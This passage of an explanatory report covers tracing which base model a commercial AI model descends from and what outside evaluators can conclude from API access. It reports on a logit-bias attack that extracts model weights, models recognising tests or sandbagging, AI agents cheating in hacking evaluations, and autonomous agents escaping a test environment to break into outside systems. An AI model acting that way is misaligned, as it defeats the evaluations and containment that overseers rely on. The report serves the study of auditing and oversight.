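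Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this kind of attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for babbage. For less than $20, they recovered both models' W matrices, up to changes that leave the outputs the same. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its W would cost less than $2,000.

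The APIs returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but callers could get the rest with logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. A caller could raise each token's score in turn to bring it into the returned list. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). GPT-6 Astra does not return log-probabilities.

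Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's hidden width unchanged, so width can be a clue to the base model where a caller can still measure it. But unrelated models often have the same width. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists seven independently trained models with the same width (4,096) and number of layers as LLaMA-2 7B.

Finer patterns in the outputs can identify the exact weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* uses the fact that a model's outputs lie on a particular high-dimensional ellipse, while *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) uses the order in which a model ranks its tokens. Both signatures are hard to forge and could help show that two services run identical weights. But fine-tuning changes them, so they can't link a fine-tuned model to its parent.

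### Agreement with a candidate parent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model's outputs match its alleged parent's more often than they match those of unrelated models. The tester sets the temperature to zero, sends the same random prompts to every model, and compares only the first token of each reply. The tester avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue with "be".

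Agreement is the share of prompts on which two models give the same token. The tester measures the suspect's agreement with the candidate parent and with several control models that are not its ancestors, then checks whether the differences could be due to chance.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is about 3.2 standard errors. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. With only 100 prompts, the same gap would be about one standard error and would be very weak evidence.

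Because each control needs its own comparison, the tester must also correct for multiple tests. With ten controls and an overall significance level of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester reports descent only if the candidate beats every control.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (its recall). The table shows the results with fewer prompts on their two sets of models.

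| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall, 1–4 billion parameters | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identified more of the real descendants but also produced more false matches. With a large sample, the test can detect weak similarities between models that merely have similar training data. The model that agreed most with a descendant was not its true parent in 7% of cases among the larger models and 11% among the smaller ones.

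The choice of controls also matters. Two unrelated medical models may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general chatbot, so a tester who suspects a medical model should include other medical models as controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones.

Most commercial models are probably much larger than the ones in this study. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that developers were not trying to hide a model's origin. A developer who deliberately altered the outputs could make the test miss a real relationship.

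### Comparing a chatbot with a base model

A chatbot receives the user's message inside a chat template, while a base model normally receives plain text. In *Stemma*, Zhang and colleagues found that this difference can ruin a comparison. They retested Model Provenance Testing on 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When the candidate was a base model and most of the suspects received their prompts through chat templates, the AUC was 0.461, no better than chance. Three other fingerprinting methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54. When every model received plain text, Model Provenance Testing reached 0.988 across all candidates. API callers usually can't remove the template, so they have to compare a templated chatbot with a plain-text base model.

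Good models often agree on right answers whether or not they are related. The *Stemma* method reduces this problem by looking for shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The tester looks for questions on which the candidate parent consistently picks the same wrong option and an unrelated model usually doesn't, and keeps the best 40 from a pool of 3,000. The suspect model answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of these 160 answers that repeat the candidate's mistakes.

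In one example using 40 selected questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the same choice as its base model on 39, while Qwen3-1.7B, from a different lineage, matched that base model on 10. On random questions, the numbers were 32 and 21. Across all the models, *Stemma* had an AUC of 0.967, and it did almost as well when the candidate was a base model. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of related ones.

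The tester needs the candidate base model's token scores to choose the questions, so the method works for open base models but not for the ones behind Claude or GPT-6. The questions also came from a public test, so a provider who expected the check could change how its model answers them.

Li and colleagues' method, *AdaptPrint*, compares finished assistants with each other. It asks the target and the candidates the same questions, chosen to suit the target's purpose, such as medical questions for a medical assistant. It also has the candidates continue the target's reply from partway through and answer a follow-up question. It then scores how closely their wording and meaning match the target's. It ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 80.6% of tests across 18 system prompts.

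Li and colleagues also tested the method on two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each under six sampling settings. The original model ranked first in 8 of the 12 tests and in the top five in 11. The result is encouraging but covers only two fine-tuned models with the same parent. The method traces them only as far as Meta's instruction-tuned model. To get from there to the base model, an investigator has to rely on Meta's documentation.

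### The direction of descent

Agreement between two models is symmetric, so it cannot show which came first. In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues introduced a method that uses log-likelihoods to determine the order. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the likelihood it assigns to that task's training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase.

For each task, their method takes the average log-likelihood per token of some example answers under a possible child, then subtracts the average under its possible parent. The score for the pair is

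score = largest difference − max(second-largest difference, |smallest difference|).

A true parent and child should differ on only one task, the one used to train the child. Suppose a developer trains model A from a base model on mathematics, then trains model B from A on summaries. With invented numbers, the scores could look like this:

| Possible parent → child | Mathematics | Summaries | Translation | Score |
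|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base → B | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The method correctly ranks A as the best candidate for B's parent. It scores every possible pair of models in both directions and picks the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small trees that they built from three base models. It found the right parent 74% of the time when they had the original training examples, and 55.8% of the time when they had similar examples that the models had not trained on. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time for a tree of seven models.

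In these tests, the method had the base model, every model in the tree and a list of the tasks. It ordered the descendants of a known base, which is easier than finding an unknown one. It also needs the log-likelihood of text that the tester supplies, which many commercial APIs do not return.

### Distillation

Distillation is the main reason that similar outputs do not prove shared weights. If a company trains its own base model on millions of another model's answers, the new model can learn the other's phrasing, most frequent answers and mistakes without receiving any of its weights. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, Kimi might resemble Claude in a fingerprint test even though it has a different base model.

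*Stemma*'s results do not show how often this would mislead a tester. Its benchmark includes distilled models but counts each as a descendant of the model whose weights it started from. Several of them, judging by their names, were distilled from DeepSeek models, but no DeepSeek model was among the candidate parents.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting distillation using the student's weights and the teacher's API. An outsider would have this access when checking whether an open-weight model was distilled from Claude. But Shi and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and image generators, so it may not work as well on language models.

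With both sets of weights, a tester can check for descent directly. The method that Thakur and Khoury published in August 2026 multiplies the weight matrices within each block of the network, which gives a square matrix M. It then splits M into two parts:

M = (tr(M)/d) I + E,

where tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models tend to develop similar identity parts, so the method ignores that part and compares the remainder, E. The final score is the average similarity of E across the blocks, close to 1 for near-identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

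Thakur and Khoury tried this on small GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters.

| Relationship to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stored at lower precision | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Some weights set to zero | 0.937 |
| Distilled from its outputs | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

Distillation made the students agree with their teachers slightly more often, but the students' weights were no more similar to their teachers' weights than those of unrelated models. This result comes from only three distilled models.

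On LLaMA-2 7B, the official chat version scored 0.995 and Code Llama, which had much more pretraining on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored 0.0004 or less, so even Code Llama was easy to tell apart from unrelated models.

The method only works on models with the same width and number of layers, and it cannot show which model is the ancestor. A developer could also try to hide the relationship. In one experiment on small networks, reliably lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by about 12%. API users can't use the method because it needs both models' weights.

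### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2. A leaked model ID suggested that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2's tokenizer matched Kimi's.

Neither clue proved that Cursor's model was built on Kimi, since Cursor could have trained a model from scratch with Kimi's tokenizer, and an internal ID can be left over from an earlier experiment. Together they were much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Kimi descendant has a 95% chance of having Kimi's tokenizer and any other model has a 5% chance, and that a leaked ID would point to Kimi 80% of the time for a descendant and 2% of the time otherwise. The first clue then favours descent by 19 to 1 and the second by 40 to 1. If the clues are independent, together they favour it by 760 to 1, which would turn initial odds of 20 to 1 against descent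 into 38 to 1 in favour.

The real clues might not be fully independent, because a company that experimented with Kimi could have reused Kimi's tokenizer and name. But Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, and its technical report says so too.

Cursor also said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into training the base, so its own training used roughly three times as much compute as the base. According to the report, Cursor continued pretraining on the code-heavy mix, did a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, updating all the weights.

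This is far more training than most lineage tests assume. Nikolić and colleagues expect a derived model to need orders of magnitude less compute than its parent, so their accuracy figures may not apply to a model like Composer 2. The additional training could have made its answers very different from Kimi's without changing its tokenizer.

Users also can't assume that Kimi has Composer 2's abilities. Cursor reports that reinforcement learning improved both the average attempt and the best of several attempts, which suggests that it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

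### Palmyra X5

The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not disclosed a base model for it. In Parikh's one-word tests, Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, were each other's nearest match. On average, each question favoured Qwen3 235B over Palmyra X5's next-nearest match by a factor of about 10. Bruckner had already matched the two models using different questions, and their answers were about as similar as two samples from a single model.

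These results show that the two models give very similar answers. One explanation is that Writer fine-tuned Qwen3 235B or another model from the same base. But Writer could also have trained a different base model on Qwen's outputs, or the two could have learned from the same data. Writer's model may also have a closer relative that neither researcher tested.

Writer has since built on another developer's model. According to Parikh, the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) names GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the base of Palmyra X5's successor. This makes it more plausible that X5 also has an outside base, but it is little help in identifying which one.

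Comparing token counts would be a cheap next test. Palmyra X5 probably receives a long hidden prefix, so a tester would have to use the differences between billed token counts, as in the Maverick case. If those differences did not match Qwen's tokenizer, descent from Qwen3 235B would be unlikely. If they matched on many unusual strings, descent would become more likely than distillation into an unrelated base, which would probably have its own tokenizer. Only Writer or a comparison of the weights could confirm descent.

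## What outside evaluators can conclude from API access

An evaluation through an API measures a deployed system on a particular date, in a configuration the evaluator knows only partly. Evaluators usually want to make broader claims, such as that a model refuses certain requests, lacks an ability, is safer than a competitor or has got worse. API results support some of these claims much better than others.

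The name of the tested model can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, and smaller versions of both models take over once a user reaches the usage limit. Someone testing this system for an afternoon could have received answers from four models, and the same questions could have gone to a different mix a month later.

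### Claims about refusals

If a tester sends the same request 20 times, each in a new conversation, and gets 18 refusals, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 70% to 97%. More repeats would narrow the interval, but the result would still apply only to that wording and configuration. To make a claim about a whole topic, the tester would need to send many differently worded requests.

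The result can also depend on the account's history, as with OpenAI's checks on GPT-5.6. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals stricter for users it flags as potentially high risk. Those users could include safety researchers who have sent hundreds of dangerous prompts. Repeating part of the test from an account without that history would help check whether the history raised the refusal rate.

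An outside evaluator can report that "on December 1, GPT-6 Astra refused 18 of 20 copies of this request, sent through the API without a system prompt," and another tester can check this. Those results don't support the stronger claim that "GPT-6 Astra refuses this request."

### Claims about inability

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that evaluators cannot reliably measure a model's dangerous abilities if they can test only the commercial version. Safeguards can hide what the model can do, and rate limits can prevent evaluators from making enough attempts. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who know the system prompt may be able to tell whether an instruction or a lack of ability caused a failure.

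A model can also fail because the evaluator stopped too early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

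A newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of Mythos Preview then completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Those two scores alone are weak evidence of improvement. If the checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. Anyone who recorded only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" could not tell which checkpoint produced a result.

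Evaluators also need to check successful results. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An evaluator who saves only the scores cannot tell a genuine solution from a shortcut that the test's designers overlooked.

### Comparisons of safety

When an evaluator compares two models through their APIs, the one with the better filter can look safer even if it would comply with more harmful requests without the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A complies with 30% of harmful requests when unfiltered and its filter stops 80% of those answers, so the deployed system complies with 6%. Model B complies with 10% and has no filter. A is safer for the public as deployed, but an approved customer who gets both models without filters would find A three times as compliant.

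Refusal rates also depend on which requests are tested. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of improvement against those attempts. Comparing the 91.5% with another company's figure would mean little if that company tested different attempts.

A change in scoring can also produce a large difference in results without any change in the model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception for an impossible coding task, which lowered the measured rate of covert actions from 57% to 2.1%. If one lab had tested GPT-5 with the old definition and another had tested a competitor with the new one, the competitor could have looked far more honest solely because the definitions differed.

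Evaluators who compare models also assume that being tested affects each model's behaviour equally. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Andon Labs and the date in GPT-5

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In September 2025 Lukas Petersson complained in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that OpenAI was making these tests unreliable by giving GPT-5 the real date. Willison had detected the hidden date a month earlier by asking for it.

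The simulated business in Petersson's example began on August 10, 2026. GPT-5 mini wrote in its reasoning that this conflicted with its "system date" of September 17, 2025, and that it could go on but should ask the user whether to simulate a start on the later date. In other excerpts it wrote that "the simulation seems simplified", that suppliers would accept payment and deliver after just an email, and that "the simulation" would deduct a $2 daily fee.

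Petersson argued that the date revealed to the model that it was in a simulation and led it to question other parts of the test. An agent that believes its suppliers are imaginary has less reason to treat them honestly, so its behavior in the test may not predict its behavior in a real business. But the excerpts do not show how much this belief changed the model's decisions. Andon Labs could not measure the effect by running the test without the date, because callers could not remove it.

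The model might also have recognised the simulation from other clues. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent in a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one human operator. Removing one clue may therefore not be enough to make a test convincing.

Under Petersson's post, a commenter named Ted, writing for OpenAI, asked whether a new API setting to override the date would solve the problem. Petersson said it would. Ted promised that OpenAI would take a serious look, but worried that adding many small options would make the API confusing. When Petersson asked again later, Ted replied that the API team mostly favoured the idea but had more urgent priorities.

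Another reader asked why Andon Labs did not replace the simulated date with today's date. According to *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*, the company had considered this, but it would then be unable to reproduce the test later with new models. Scores from September and the following March would come from simulations with different dates. The fix would also help only at the start of a run, because simulated days pass faster than real ones and the hidden date would soon stop matching the simulated one.

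The reader then objected that newer models would know about events after any date fixed in the test, and would realise that the date was false. Andon Labs replied that it sets the date in the future. That avoids the problem as long as the model has no other source for the real date. A third reader pointed out that a provider could run hidden web searches during a test, in which case overriding the date would not be enough.

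The problem was still there in February 2026, when a programmer posted *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* on OpenAI's developer forum. The programmer had told four models to behave as though the date was February 6. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did so. GPT-5 mini gave the real date, February 12, with the explanation that it followed the system message over the developer's instruction. The programmer wanted to test an agent's scheduling skill, but the results partly measured how each model resolves conflicting instructions.

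A reply to that post contained what was supposedly GPT-5.2's hidden prompt, with instructions to be concise and avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has not confirmed the text, but if it is genuine, it could explain part of any difference in flattery between GPT-5.2 and a competitor.

### Leaderboard entries that differ from the released model

A published score may belong to a version that customers cannot use. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the site, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version Meta had optimised for conversation. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd when LMArena, which runs the site, later tested it.

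LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was customised. Meta, which had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, replied that it routinely tries custom variants. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions.

Later that month, researchers from Cohere and several universities alleged in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private variants on LMArena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. LMArena said the study contained factual errors.

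Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every variant is equally good. If 27 variants have the same true rating and each measured rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest measured rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A new set of votes on the chosen variant would remove this bias, and testing the released model directly would deal with both problems.

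### Claims that a model got worse

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse took the results as proof.

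Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not necessarily a loss of capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was not, so neither score showed much skill at the task. Many of the June programs failed only because the model had put formatting marks around the code.

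The researchers later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. So the criticism was right about the original test, but customers who relied on that instruction did get worse answers. To find out whether the ability itself has declined, an evaluator has to try other prompts that might restore the earlier accuracy.

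Changing only the prompt can alter a model's behaviour, and even the date in it may matter. In a 2023 test that Willison quotes, Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This was one person's test of one task, but it suggests that a provider that includes the current date in the prompt could cause seasonal changes in behaviour without changing the weights.

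Users can be right that answers have got worse but wrong about the cause. In September 2025, Anthropic confirmed that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers since August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests sent to the wrong servers, outputs with odd characters or broken code, and a fault that made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

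Users complained again in March 2026, this time mainly about the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes in its products:

| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Less thinking before each answer |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive sessions |
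| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Worse programming |

According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected. A tester who used it to check the complaints would have found nothing wrong, and might have concluded that users had imagined the decline. The changes also affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic's own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

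The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing a decline. The company found a 3% drop on one test, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only after running a broader set of evaluations and removing lines from the prompt one at a time.

A drop of a few percentage points in a model's success rate is hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose the true rate falls from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 3,800 separate tasks before the change and as many after it. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number, but an outside tester can do that only if the old version is still available.

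One user quoted by InfoQ said it felt deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used the old one, and asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes. InfoQ also reports complaints that Claude Code passed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expected, which they could see only in its detailed logs. Testers investigating a suspected decline should save those logs as well as the answers.

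### Tests with the safeguards off

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 show how much more an evaluator can learn when the developer cooperates. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security design and did not deliberately plant any way to break in. It then tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

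AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, so its true success rate in that setup is very likely above 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

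The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also says the results do not reflect how the model performs with safeguards on, as they are for the public.

An ordinary API user who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a network would probably meet refusals, blocked answers and perhaps a suspended account. A user who concluded from this that the model could not compromise a well-defended network would be wrong about the weights. But AISI's result would be just as misleading if used to estimate how often a member of the public could carry out such an attack. To judge the public risk, an evaluator needs to know what the model can do without safeguards and how reliably the safeguards stop people who try to get around them.

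### How much access an audit needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because no one can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive. Auditors also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

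Auditors with white-box access, meaning full access to the weights and the network's internal activity, can search for failures much more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability reappears. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor with only black-box access can collect examples in which the model doesn't pander. Also showing that the model's internal states contain no information about whether the user is liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence.

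"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In the lyrics case, this would have been more useful than the weights, because an auditor could have searched the data for the song.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum, arguing that they provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, work on any kind of model, and are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage disappears if the provider gives the auditor different filters from those the public gets, or if the model detects the audit and behaves differently.

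Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of extra access on three tasks. For each task, they trained small networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, how many queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see.

More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than deeper access did in estimating how differently a model treats two groups. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in catching a developer who had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to another input. In a third task, detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, seeing one hidden layer helped a great deal. Deeper access added little, and it did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditing network had not been trained on.

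Only the lie-detection task used large language models. The others used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Even so, they are evidence that an auditor who is refused the weights could sometimes compensate by making more queries, but that extra queries would be a poor substitute when the auditor suspects the developer of manipulating the answers.

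Time also limits what outside evaluators can conclude. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They could find obvious weaknesses but had little time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

Outside evaluators may get little access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

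### Why developers withhold access

Developers have several reasons to withhold weights, base models and prompts. Someone who stole the weights could remove most of the refusal training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples, and no filter or account ban would stop them using the result. A base model has had no refusal training. Evaluators sometimes receive a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist but not to refuse, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack.

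Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a network's width, and details of the training data could help a competitor copy a model. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Information about filters could help attackers get around them. Supervising outside evaluators also takes staff time.

These reasons do not apply equally to everything companies withhold. Charnock and colleagues place the system prompt in the least sensitive of their three levels of disclosure, so under their scheme even a company that prioritizes security would share it with evaluators. Evaluators could also use it to answer many of the questions that outsiders now have to investigate through dates and token counts.

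For the more sensitive material, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in secure rooms on the company's premises. They point out that international nuclear inspectors already work on site. Confidentiality agreements could cover auditors just as they cover employees, who may pose a greater risk because competitors often recruit them.

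By September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Readers of an outside evaluation therefore need to know what access the evaluators had and whether the company could edit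 the report.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

For every claim, an evaluator should record the exact model or snapshot name, the date, the full system prompt and the number of repeats. The table lists the minimum evidence each claim needs and what else to record.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses X | Repeated requests in several wordings, each in a new conversation, through both the app and the API | Stop reasons, the model that answered, the account's history |
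| The model cannot do X | Many attempts with a large budget and no refusals or fallbacks; for dangerous abilities, a test with safeguards off | Computing budget, tools, stop reasons, full transcripts |
| Model A is safer than model B | The same requests and scoring rules for both, with filter blocks counted separately from the models' own refusals | Billed tokens, stop reasons, any sign that a model recognised the test |
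| The model got worse | The same large test before and after, in the same product and with the same settings | Reasoning effort, billed tokens, raw answers, results from both the app and the API |
| A leaderboard score applies to the model on sale | A new test of the released version | The names of both versions, how many variants the company tried |
| The endpoint serves the model it names | An equality test against a trusted copy, or hardware attestation | Host, sampling settings, billed tokens |
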